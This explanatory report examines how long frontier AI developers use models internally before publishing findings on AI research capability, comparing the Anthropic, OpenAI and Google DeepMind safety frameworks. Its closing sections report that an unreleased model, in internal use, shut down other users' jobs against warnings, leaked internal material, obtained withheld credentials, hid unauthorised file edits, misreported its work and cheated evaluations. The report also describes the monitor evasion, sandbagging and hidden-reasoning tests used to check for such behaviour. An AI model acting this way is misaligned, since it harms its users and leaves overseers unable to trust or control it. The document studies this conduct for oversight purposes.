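# The timing of AI research capability findings and the internal use of frontier models

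## From training to release: the dates that matter

Frontier AI models are the most capable models of their time. The companies that build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, increasingly use them for AI research. AI research capability is a model's ability to automate or speed up the research and engineering that produce better AI models. Developers test for this capability and publish their findings, usually when they release the model or in a report issued every few months. By then, their own staff have often had the model for some time. In *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues put the usual interval at weeks or months.

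Those weeks matter because a model that helps with AI research can help build its own successor. An outside analysis found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly in November 2026 as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

### The stages in order

Training has two broad phases. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of it. In post-training, the developer turns the result into an assistant or agent that follows instructions. Along the way, the developer saves working copies of the model, called snapshots. Staff can load a snapshot and give it tasks while training continues, so the model a company eventually announces under a single name is the last in a series of snapshots.

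The main public record of a model's tests is its system card, a document on the model's abilities, tests and risks that the developer usually publishes at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports results from the final snapshot unless otherwise noted, but staff began using an early version on 24 February, six weeks before the card came out.

Internal use begins when the developer's staff, or automated agents working for them, start using an unreleased model for real work. Many sources call this "internal deployment", but their definitions differ. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define it as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that develops it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object that this excludes models that a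 company both sells and uses for its own sensitive work. They count any model that does "privileged tasks" inside the lab. Their definition seems better for judging risk inside the company, since a model can still harm a training pipeline after it goes on sale. For questions of timing, the period before release matters most, because outsiders then have no access to the model and usually no documents about it.

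The starting date of internal use is imprecise because a handful of engineers may get a snapshot well before everybody else. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* reproduces a chart from the nonprofit evaluator METR that places each of Anthropic's internal snapshots at the date when most employees could use it. This convention is sensible, but it excludes any earlier use by a small research team.

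The work is mostly what human AI researchers do at a keyboard. Models write and debug code, run experiments, generate and filter training data, and analyse results. They also help evaluate other models and maintain the computing infrastructure. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's disclosure that its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases.

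In April 2025 Stix and colleagues could only sketch a future in which models propose ideas, write the code to test them, run the experiments and merge the results into the company's codebase. Things have moved since. The newsletter writer Liberty (2026), in *Living One Model Ahead*, relays OpenAI's own figure for mid-August 2026: its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. (That measures how much the agents run, which is not the same as how much they achieve.)

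At some point the developer has to decide what the model's abilities mean under its safety framework, the policy that sets out how it will handle more dangerous models. These frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, fixed in advance, that call for stronger precautions or reporting. The wording varies by company. A capability finding is the developer's stated conclusion about whether a model has crossed such a threshold. For example, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the company's threshold for automated AI R&D (research and development), and added that the model was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers.

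Policies usually schedule testing during training, before deployment and after deployment, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. But no single test yields a finding about AI research capability. Anthropic has drawn on task-based tests, a survey of its own staff, the trend in its models' capability scores and outside testing. Staff can answer such a survey only after working with the model, so a developer could gather much of this evidence before internal use begins, but not all of it.

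The developer then has to publish the conclusion, either in the system card or in a periodic document such as Anthropic's Risk Report. Anthropic began these reports in February 2026 to cover the risks of its models taken together. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), they come out every three to six months rather than with each new model.

The dates can be months apart. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covered its models as of 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed on 5 November, about sixteen weeks after the July date. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold at the time.

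Public release normally comes last, and it need not be a single event. Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had additional safeguards that block high-risk tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it. A release date for the model is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the form.

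### Why a model stays inside for a while

Testing accounts for part of the delay, and few people object to it. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) describes the months of safety testing, evaluation and refinement before major models come out as welcome. Cautious internal use can also reveal problems. OpenAI reported that one internal model, designed to work autonomously for very long periods, showed unwanted behaviour that the company's existing deployment evaluations had not captured. Staff noticed it because they had limited and monitored the model's use.

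Before release, a company also has to turn the model into a product. The podcaster Patel (2026) lists the steps in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*. The company has to build classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content) and user interfaces, arrange secure hosting with cloud partners, and deal with lawyers and communications staff. It also has to train the model further in skills that customers want but AI researchers do not need, such as designing PowerPoint slides. Internal research use can continue during all of this work.

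The effect of competition is harder to predict, because it can either speed up or delay release. A company earns nothing from customers on a model it keeps internal. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* notes that OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it and kept o1 secret for ten months, but holds that competitive pressure now makes companies release models fairly soon after training and evaluation. But a model that speeds up research is worth most to a company while its rivals lack it. Liberty quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI, calling the model Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn’t generally available". Sottiaux wrote that it had let the team bring some plans forward by six months.

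By late 2026 the second pressure seems to be growing. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources, who describe unreleased models at both companies as far more powerful than the public ones. The sources are anonymous, and Sottiaux was talking about the company's own product, so this is weaker evidence than a measurement.

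### Three lags

Three intervals describe the timing. The finding lag runs from the start of internal use to the developer's conclusion about the capability threshold. The disclosure lag runs from that conclusion to its publication. The release lag runs from the start of internal use to public release. A hypothetical model, Heron, illustrates how these intervals can differ.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
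| 2 March | Staff start using a snapshot of Heron for research |
| 20 April | The developer concludes that Heron has not crossed its AI research threshold |
| 12 May | The developer publishes that conclusion in a periodic report |
| 9 June | Heron goes on general sale |

Heron has a finding lag of 49 days, a disclosure lag of 22 days and a release lag of 99 days. If the developer had instead published its conclusion in a system card on release day, the disclosure lag would have been 50 days and the other two would not have changed. The finding and disclosure lags would then add up to the release lag, so an outsider who knew only when staff got the model and when the card came out could work out the total but not the split. The split matters because a company in that position may have reached its conclusion in the first week and kept it from the public for three months, or it may have used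 the model for three months without knowing what it could do and reached its conclusion only the night before release.

A long release lag is therefore weak evidence of a late finding. If the developer had tested Heron thoroughly in February and reached its conclusion before anyone used the model for research, there would have been no finding lag, but Heron would still have gone on sale on 9 June.

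Staggered access and new snapshots make the numbers even less precise. If only thirty engineers had Heron on 2 March and most staff got it on 16 March, METR's convention would shorten the finding lag to 35 days. If the developer kept training and gave staff a stronger snapshot on 4 May, the 20 April finding would describe a weaker model than the one staff were now using for research. A new finding lag would have started on 4 May without any announcement.

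In the last variation, Heron never goes on sale. Its release lag then never ends, and if the developer's only duty to report a finding is tied to release, it never has to report the finding, however much research Heron does. This could plausibly happen. Anthropic held Claude Mythos Preview back from general release, though it still published a system card. Stix and colleagues point to Safe Superintelligence, whose stated plan is a single product, a safe superintelligence, and infer that the company will very likely keep every earlier model internal. Mills reports a debate at Anthropic and OpenAI about reserving future frontier models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

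### Misuse by outsiders and acceleration inside the company

Many of the dangers that developers test for are things other people might do with a model, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. Before release, those people can't use the model unless they steal its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or work for the developer, so a finding on release day still comes before most of the danger. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) likens this kind of testing to crash tests for cars, which suit a product whose main risk is to the consumer. AI research capability is different because the developer already has the model, the computing power, the codebase and the researchers. AI research can therefore start to accelerate on the first day of internal use, with no outsider involved. The effects could also reach beyond the developer.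 Anthropic warns in its policy that automated AI research alone could speed up progress so much that all the other threats the policy lists develop very quickly.

A developer has until release to reach a finding about misuse by the public, but acceleration inside the company can begin with first internal use. A finding that arrives with a release, or in a periodic report, may come too late to govern research the developer has already done with the model. How much the delay matters depends on how much the model speeds up that research. If Heron is only slightly more useful to researchers than the model before it, 49 days without a finding matter little. If it doubles the pace of their work, the developer makes about 98 days' worth of progress in that time, and some of it may already be in Heron's successor.

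## What triggers a finding in developers' own frameworks

Whether a developer reaches its finding before internal research begins depends partly on what its framework requires and when. Anthropic used to test its models at set points in training but now mainly follows a calendar schedule. OpenAI assesses models it plans to release and some agents that only its staff will use. Google DeepMind tests its strongest models regularly, and reviews the risks before a large internal deployment if the model has reached one of its research thresholds.

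Each company wrote its own framework and can change it. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026 and had amended the new one four times by July. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind thresholds below come from their 2025 frameworks, which either company may have revised since.

### Anthropic in 2025: testing at set points in training

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model needed full testing if preliminary checks showed that it was "notably more capable" than the last one Anthropic had fully tested. A model could qualify through a fourfold gain in effective compute or through six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Effective compute combines the computation used in training with improvements in algorithms, so a model with a fourfold gain performs as if Anthropic had trained the older one with four times the computation. The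 Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy, could also order full testing at any time.

In full testing, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold. If it couldn't, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. Ideally, it would finish the tests and decide within about a month of the model qualifying for them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. Before deploying the model, they told the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body with a role in Anthropic's governance.

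A model could trigger this process even if its developer had no plan to release it. Anthropic promised to publish summaries of its capability reports when it deployed a model. It expected to share details about undeployed models with a US government body instead, so the public might never see a finding about one of them.

Version 2.2 had two thresholds for AI research:

- **AI R&D-4:** the model can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic who works only remotely.
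- **AI R&D-5:** the model can dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic defined this as two years of progress, at the average rate from early 2018 to early 2024, within a single year.

Anthropic put that average at roughly 35× a year in effective compute: 4.2× from more training computation, 2.8× from better algorithms and 3× from improvements after training. Over two years, this compounds to 35 × 35, or 1,225×, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000×.

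When a model crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, Anthropic had to meet a higher security standard and make a written case that it had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend. At AI R&D-5, it expected to need security that could stop state-level attackers from stealing the model's weights. If it could not meet the AI R&D-4 security standard, even with interim measures, it had to delete the model's weights and pause the training of any model at least as capable. But once the security and the written case were in place, version 2.2 put no limit on how much research the model could do.

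By early 2026 the lower threshold had become difficult to apply. On 10 February Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy with one that no longer included AI R&D-4.

### The 2026 rewrite: reports on a schedule

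Anthropic attributed the rewrite to competition, arguing in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that if one developer pauses while others continue with weaker protections, the least careful developers will set the pace. It dropped its pledge to pause, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic also dropped its testing intervals, so it no longer has to run tests after a fourfold gain in effective compute. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with evaluation results for each model the report covers.

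Every publicly deployed model is in scope. If only staff used a model, version 3.0 required Anthropic to include it only when the company determined that it could pose significant risks "above and beyond those posed by our public models". Anthropic would always include any model it was using for large-scale, fully autonomous research, but a model that carries out tasks for human researchers doesn't necessarily qualify, however much it speeds them up.

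Risk Reports are months apart, so Anthropic added two duties for the time between them. When it publicly deployed a model that it judged "significantly more capable" than any in the latest report, it had to publish a discussion of how the new model changed the report's analysis. It could do this in the system card. It also had to publish such a discussion within 30 days of determining that an internal model was in scope.

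Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps this structure but changes the comparison. A Risk Report must now cover an internal model if Anthropic has determined that its risks significantly exceed those of models in a prior Risk Report. The comparison includes only risks from automated R&D and from misaligned models in high-stakes settings. For publications between reports, Anthropic compares the model with every model whose risks it has already analysed in public, including in system cards.

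Under version 3.0, Anthropic could leave an internal model out of its Risk Reports if it had already released an equally risky model, even if no Risk Report had yet covered a model of that kind. It can no longer do that. But once a Risk Report has covered one powerful internal model, Anthropic can now leave out later internal models that pose about the same risk, even if the public still has no comparable model.

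Version 3.4 also introduced a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic used all 30 days for the report it published on 14 August, which covered the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A model that staff started using on 16 July therefore might not be covered until the next report, due by mid-February 2027, about seven months after they started using it.

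The 30-day duty shortens that wait only if Anthropic makes the relevant determination, and the policy sets no deadline for making it. Suppose the developer of Heron, the hypothetical model that staff start using on 2 March, followed version 3.4. If it determines on 20 April that Heron's research risks significantly exceed those of any model it has publicly analysed, it has to publish by 20 May. If it determines this on 1 June, the deadline is 1 July, though it would probably have to publish sooner because of the public release on 9 June. If it hasn't made that determination by the release, whether because it found little extra risk or because it is still assessing the model, the policy requires nothing specific to Heron before then.

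The rewrite moved the time limit from reaching a finding to publishing it. Version 2.2 had a soft limit of about a month for reaching a finding, but no limit for publishing one about an unreleased model. Under version 3.4, Anthropic has 30 days to publish a finding of significantly higher risk, but no deadline for reaching one.

If Anthropic started using an in-scope model internally between two Risk Reports, it must explain in the next report how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. This explanation seems useful for accountability, but it can't affect research the model has already done.

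The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still have the final say on whether the risk assessment is adequate. The board and the trust receive the report afterwards, and they have to approve it only when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models make the risk unavoidable.

### The exact threshold in version 3.4

Anthropic now counts either substitution or acceleration as crossing its automated R&D threshold. Substitution means its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. If those employees cost $1 billion a year, models that could do all their work for $5 billion would count.

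Full substitution would be a late signal, because AI could speed up research a great deal while people still do part of the work. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the evaluator criticised Anthropic's February Risk Report for overlooking this possibility. The acceleration route deals with it, and has four conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress in overall AI capabilities at double the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research.
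- The new rate is also double the fastest rate that Anthropic has seen without such contributions, measured over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

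Doubling the rate of progress has a larger effect than doubling a year's gain. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which training computation grows 3× and algorithms become 3× as efficient, for an effective scale-up of 9×. At double the rate, two such years of progress fit into one, so the scale-up is 81× (9 × 9) rather than 18× (9 × 2).

The same arithmetic works for other rates. If $g$ is the normal yearly scale-up and $s$ is the speed-up factor (the rate of AI progress with AI assistance divided by the rate expected without it), then a year with AI assistance gives a scale-up of $g^s$. With $g = 9$, a speed-up factor of 1.5 gives 27×. This is only a third of 81×, but it represents 1.5 years of normal progress, three-quarters of the two years that 81× represents.

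The example also helps explain why Anthropic separates the rate of progress from the productivity of its researchers. Suppose AI speeds up work on algorithms while computing power still grows 3× a year. For overall progress to reach 81× in a year, algorithms would have to become 27× as efficient, which is three years of ordinary algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3). Algorithmic progress would therefore have to triple its pace for overall progress to double. Anthropic also notes that doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

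Anthropic took several attempts to reach this wording. In version 3.0, it set the threshold at a model that "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could refer to either AI capabilities or researchers' productivity, and in version 3.1, in April, Anthropic specified capabilities. In version 3.4, it settled a harder case, in which AI does a lot of the research but overall progress is steady or slowing.

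For example, suppose new ideas are getting harder to find, so that without AI the yearly scale-up would have fallen from 9× to 3×, but AI assistance keeps it at 9×. Since 9 is 3 × 3, AI has doubled the rate of progress relative to what it would have been, a speed-up factor of 2. But progress is no faster than it used to be, so Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed. It reasons that such a trend might simply continue, while the threshold should capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI faster and faster. That aim is reasonable, but it means that half of a company's progress could depend on its models without the company having crossed the threshold.

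A fast year counts towards the doubling if Anthropic attributes the speed to AI. If Anthropic attributes it to more staff or computing power instead, the year can go into the baseline, and later years would have to be faster to reach the doubling. In August, Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI explained its 2025 speed-up, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026).

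The words "observe or expect" let Anthropic reach a finding before any model has crossed the threshold. It did so on 10 November 2026, when it wrote in an amended prospectus (a document that a company files before selling shares to the public) that it had met the threshold. It based this finding on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both judgments can be true.

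A finding based on expectations could come before the internal use it concerns. Outsiders can't tell whether this one did, because Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

### What Anthropic has to do after a crossing

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that when Anthropic crosses the threshold, it commits to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of planned safety work. It does not have to restrict research use of its models. The goals include ambitious security research, systematic tests of how Claude behaves, and better internal attempts to break the safeguards on released models. Anthropic completed the last of these goals on 6 October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, about a month before it declared the threshold met.

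Anthropic's most relevant goal for internal use is what it calls an "eyes on everything" state. The company plans to keep logs of all critical AI development activity and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by employees or models. This would help it see what its agents are doing, but would not cap the number of agents or the amount of research they do.

Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry. A developer past the threshold should be able to argue convincingly that even malicious insiders with the highest access could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require an internal usage policy with controls that even the chief executive could not easily bypass. Anthropic does not commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

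Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations, both of which depend on its rivals. In the first, it has clear evidence that only it has, or will soon have, a model over the threshold. It would then delay as needed until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and it would delay until its own precautions were at least as good as theirs. Neither commitment covers the situation that seems most likely in practice, where some rivals are close and their precautions are weak or unknown. Anthropic may pause in that case but doesn't have to.

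Crossing the threshold can also make external review mandatory. Anthropic must obtain at least one external review when a Risk Report both covers a "highly capable" model (one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold) and redacts information that readers need to judge the overall risk. It asks reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving the report. It is unclear how this rule applies to the November finding, which did not rest on any current model. Anthropic wrote in the filing that it was still "evaluating the implications".

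On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic's chief executive describes the company's recent voluntary actions as first steps that it hopes to formalise over time (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). While the pause lasts, a new model is less likely to trigger the duty to publish an analysis at public deployment, so more depends on the Risk Report schedule and on what Anthropic decides about its internal models.

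### OpenAI: planned releases and significant internal agents

OpenAI's equivalent policy is its Preparedness Framework. Under Version 2, from April 2025, OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement as one of three categories of risk, alongside cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons. Each category has a High and a Critical threshold.

OpenAI rates a model High in self-improvement when its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. It defines Critical as fully automated AI research, with two indicators. The leading indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The lagging indicator is an improvement of a whole model generation, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, at a pace the company can sustain for several months.

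OpenAI's lagging indicator requires progress at five times the 2024 rate, while Anthropic's threshold is a doubling. The companies use different baselines, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large. Three months at five times the normal pace would produce 15 months of ordinary progress. If OpenAI had to wait for this indicator, it would have made most of that progress before reaching its finding. The leading indicator could give an earlier warning if OpenAI recognises when it has a superhuman research scientist.

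The framework covers any frontier model that OpenAI plans to deploy externally. It also covers any agentic system (one that can act with some independence) that substantially advances the frontier of capability, explicitly including significant agents that OpenAI deploys only internally. This coverage is broader than that of Anthropic's scope clause because OpenAI has to conclude that an internal agent is a substantial advance, but not that it poses extra risk.

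An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it deploys a model with High capability. In the self-improvement category, these are mainly security controls against theft. A model with Critical capability also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI intends to deploy it. OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified controls that would meet the Critical standard. On paper, this is the strictest consequence in any of these frameworks, but it applies only at the highest threshold.

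Publication still depends on deployment. OpenAI commits to publishing its test results for major deployments, along with its reasons for going ahead. It may therefore have to evaluate an agent that only its staff use, but not have to publish the results.

### Google DeepMind: a review before large internal deployments

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, two of them concern machine learning research. A model reaches the acceleration level if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the automation level if it can fully automate the work of any team at Google that focuses on improving AI, at roughly comparable total cost. Anthropic, by contrast, would accept models that cost five times as much as its staff.

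Google DeepMind runs early warning evaluations on its strongest models, with alert thresholds set below the critical levels so that a model should trigger an alert before it becomes dangerous. If a model reaches a critical level, the company prepares a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Internal governance councils review the safety case before the model's external launch. In the 2025 version of its framework, the company extended this review to large-scale internal deployments of models that have reached the machine learning research levels.

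Of the three companies' rules, this comes closest to requiring a finding before internal use. It has two weaknesses. First, a small research team may be able to use the model heavily before the deployment counts as large-scale. Second, the acceleration level is defined by what has already happened. A new model can't have accelerated AI development before anybody has used it, so on a literal reading, it could enter internal use below the level and reach the level while in use. The early warning tests could catch such a model, but the safeguard would then depend on how well the tests predict the model's effect on real research.

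Google DeepMind sets no deadline for publishing a finding. If a model reaches a critical level and poses a serious unmitigated risk to public safety, the company aims to share information with the appropriate government authorities.

### Who starts the clock

| Framework | What prompts an assessment | Who decides | What the company must publish | What a crossing means for internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
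| Anthropic 2.2 (May 2025) | 4× effective compute, or six months of later improvements | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Summaries when it deploys a model | Stronger security, with a pause in training if it falls short |
| Anthropic 3.4 (July 2026) | Risk Report every 3–6 months; release of a significantly more capable model; an internal model only if Anthropic judges that it adds significant risk | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Risk Reports; an analysis at release, or within 30 days of the judgement about an internal model | No automatic limit; delay in two situations that depend on rivals |
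| OpenAI Version 2 (April 2025) | A planned external deployment, or an agent that substantially advances the frontier, even if only staff use it | Chief executive or delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Results for major deployments | Security controls at High; a halt to development at Critical until safeguards exist |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Regular early warning tests | Internal governance councils | No public deadline | A safety case before large-scale internal deployment |

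In every current row, the company can decide by its own judgement whether anything is due. Anthropic judges whether an internal model's risks "significantly exceed" earlier ones, OpenAI whether an agent is a substantial advance, and Google DeepMind whether an internal deployment is large-scale. None of these terms has a numerical threshold. A company could apply them honestly and still start the clock late, because some of the evidence comes only from internal use.

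Fixed intervals let outsiders see when a company misses a deadline. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after the end of the three-month interval its policy then set. Its Risk Reports still have a fixed schedule, so a late report would be just as visible. But the policy sets no deadline for judgements about internal models, so outsiders could not tell if one was late.

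## What developers check before staff use a model

In February 2026, Anthropic tested an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, for a day before most of its staff could use it. It had never done this before. The model had shown signs of very strong general capabilities during training, and Anthropic worried that it might damage the company's own systems. Staff began using an early version on 24 February. Anthropic published its finding on AI research capability 42 days later, on 7 April.

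| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Shortly before 24 February | A small team tests an early version for 24 hours |
| 24 February | Staff start using the model; Anthropic publishes version 3.0 of its policy and its first Risk Report |
| Some weeks before 7 April | Several outside companies get early access |
| 7 April | Anthropic publishes the system card and a separate report on misalignment risk, and announces a limited release |

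The finding lag and the disclosure lag therefore add up to 42 days, but the dates don't show how the total divides.

### The 24-hour review

Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic let staff use a model snapshot as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Staff could use these early snapshots in coding tools where the model takes many actions without a person approving each one. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic kept the first usable version out of those tools and gave it only to a small testing group.

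Specialists in alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends), security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. In one, an AI investigator put the model through simulated scenarios and looked for bad behaviour. The team repeated this after suppressing the model's internal signals associated with recognising a test, in case the model behaved well only when those signals were active.

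Other assessments measured skills that a misaligned model could use to hide its actions. The team tested whether the model could evade safeguards, whether it deliberately did badly on tests of dangerous capabilities, and how well it could reason without writing its reasoning down. The team also replayed a week of real staff requests to coding agents and reviewed the model's recent behaviour in training. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys. Research leaders then reviewed a single recommendation before lifting the block.

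The team found no evidence that the model was consistently pursuing goals of its own, and recommended going ahead. The model refused to help steal weights or keys, even under pressure. In one test it told the user about a malicious instruction that the testers had planted.

However, the model was better than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, at completing a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. It could also do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes it more plausible that it could plan something without leaving a readable trace. It sometimes misrepresented its own work, for example by reporting steps it had not carried out or submitting mathematical proofs it knew were wrong.

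The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, called the step before internal use "potentially the most important decision point", because a badly misaligned model could do fatal damage without leaving the company. On that view, the day Anthropic spent on the decision was short, though it had spent no time on this step for previous models.

### What only later use revealed

The review missed the worst behaviour. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with early versions of the model. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation job, and it shut down similar jobs belonging to every other user, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another, the model posted internal technical material on a public web page, which the user had not wanted. Early versions also searched the memory of running programs for login credentials,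 and several times obtained ones Anthropic had deliberately withheld.

In rare cases the model seemed to hide what it had done. It once found a way to edit files it had no permission to change, then made sure the edits would not appear in the project's change history. Anthropic thinks the model was taking reckless shortcuts on tasks people had given it, not pursuing a hidden goal. The company trained later versions against this behaviour and saw no clear cover-ups in the final one. But it acknowledged that it had not known how risky the model was when it first gave it to staff.

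Anthropic's explanation for why its review missed the worst incidents is convincing. They came from long sessions on computers connected to a network, which its AI investigator finds hard to simulate. They were also rare, so a team would have to read a very large number of transcripts to find one. A small testing group gives a model less varied work than a whole company does, but widening the group would defeat the purpose of holding the model back. The deadline also pushed the team to focus on the most blatant failures, which is the only one of these problems that a longer review would solve.

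Anthropic described the exercise as a coarse check for the most acute risks, but thought it worthwhile. It said it would repeat the check for future models, with practice runs on an earlier snapshot and more testing inside the tools staff use.

### Safe to use is not the same as below the threshold

The review was meant to find out whether the model might harm Anthropic from the inside. None of the assessments Anthropic lists was designed to measure how much the model would speed up AI research. A model could fail them all and be no help to researchers, or pass them all and still double the pace of research, since a perfectly obedient assistant might be the most useful kind.

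Passing the check on behaviour probably makes the check on research capability more urgent. Anthropic writes that it came to use Mythos Preview quite broadly because the model was so reliable, often with more freedom and less human involvement than earlier models had. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that by 7 April the model was widely used inside the company for research and development, model training and security, sometimes with little human interaction. It also worked extensively as an autonomous agent, though it couldn't manage access controls. A good result on behaviour therefore allowed six weeks of research use, during which the public had no finding on the model's research capability.

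Anthropic had some idea of the model's abilities on 24 February because it had tested snapshots throughout training. It makes its formal determination later, based on the versions it might release and the trends it saw during training. In April, as now, a model could cross the threshold through either substitution or acceleration.

### The evidence that did not need staff use

Anthropic could have collected some of its evidence before giving the model to anyone outside a testing group. This includes results from its automated research tasks, such as speeding up a piece of code or training a small language model more efficiently. These tasks once helped rule out dangerous capability, because a model that failed them probably couldn't accelerate research very much. Mythos Preview, however, achieved a 399-fold speed-up on the hardest code-optimisation task, where Anthropic equates a 300-fold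 speed-up with 40 hours of human work. It missed the 40-hour mark on only one task, writing a compiler, where it passed 77.2% of the complex tests against a target of 90%. Anthropic concluded that the tasks no longer provided evidence that a model was below the threshold.

(The model also found two new ways to cheat on these tasks. In a forecasting exercise, for example, it located the data that the grader would use and trained on it. Anthropic excluded the attempts it caught.)

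External partners tested an early snapshot of the model on an unpublished machine learning problem. It rediscovered four of the five key insights, while Opus 4.6 had found two. The testers estimated that an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to find and implement those four. They also found that the model was poor at judging which ideas were good, and warned that the problem was unusually easy to check, which makes it easier for AI than most research. The research organisations METR and Epoch AI also tested the model before release.

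Anthropic's other main measurement was a capability index that combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Anthropic plotted its best models' scores over time, fitted one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, and divided the second slope by the first. A ratio of 2 would mean capabilities had started to improve twice as fast. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where Anthropic separated the earlier models from the later ones. Mythos Preview's score is also uncertain, because few benchmarks are hard enough to measure a model this capable accurately.

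By one of Anthropic's own measures, progress may well have doubled. Its argument that the model had not crossed the threshold depends on what caused the increase. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify and concluded that AI had not significantly helped them make those advances. It calls this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it can least substantiate in public, because the details are commercially sensitive. It gave external reviewers more information.

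Using this trend to judge a new model has another problem. The slope up to Mythos Preview reflects whatever help earlier models gave in building it. Mythos Preview's own effect on progress could show up only in its successors. No developer can measure a new model's effect on the day staff first get it, and Anthropic still could not measure Mythos Preview's six weeks later, so it had to predict it.

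None of this evidence could have shown by itself that the model was below a threshold. The tasks were too easy, the outside tests showed a large improvement, and the trend had steepened. If Anthropic had needed to reach a finding on 24 February, it would have had to rely on the interviews and whatever its testers had noticed in a day. Under the policy it replaced that day, it would have had to treat the model as over a threshold unless it could show otherwise.

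### The evidence that came from six weeks of use

Anthropic reached its conclusion mainly because staff had used Mythos Preview extensively in their daily work, and it did not seem close to replacing research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer made this qualitative judgement by talking to employees and observing how research was going. Anthropic admits that it is hard to show outsiders the basis for this judgement, because the model does so well on the kinds of tasks that make good formal tests.

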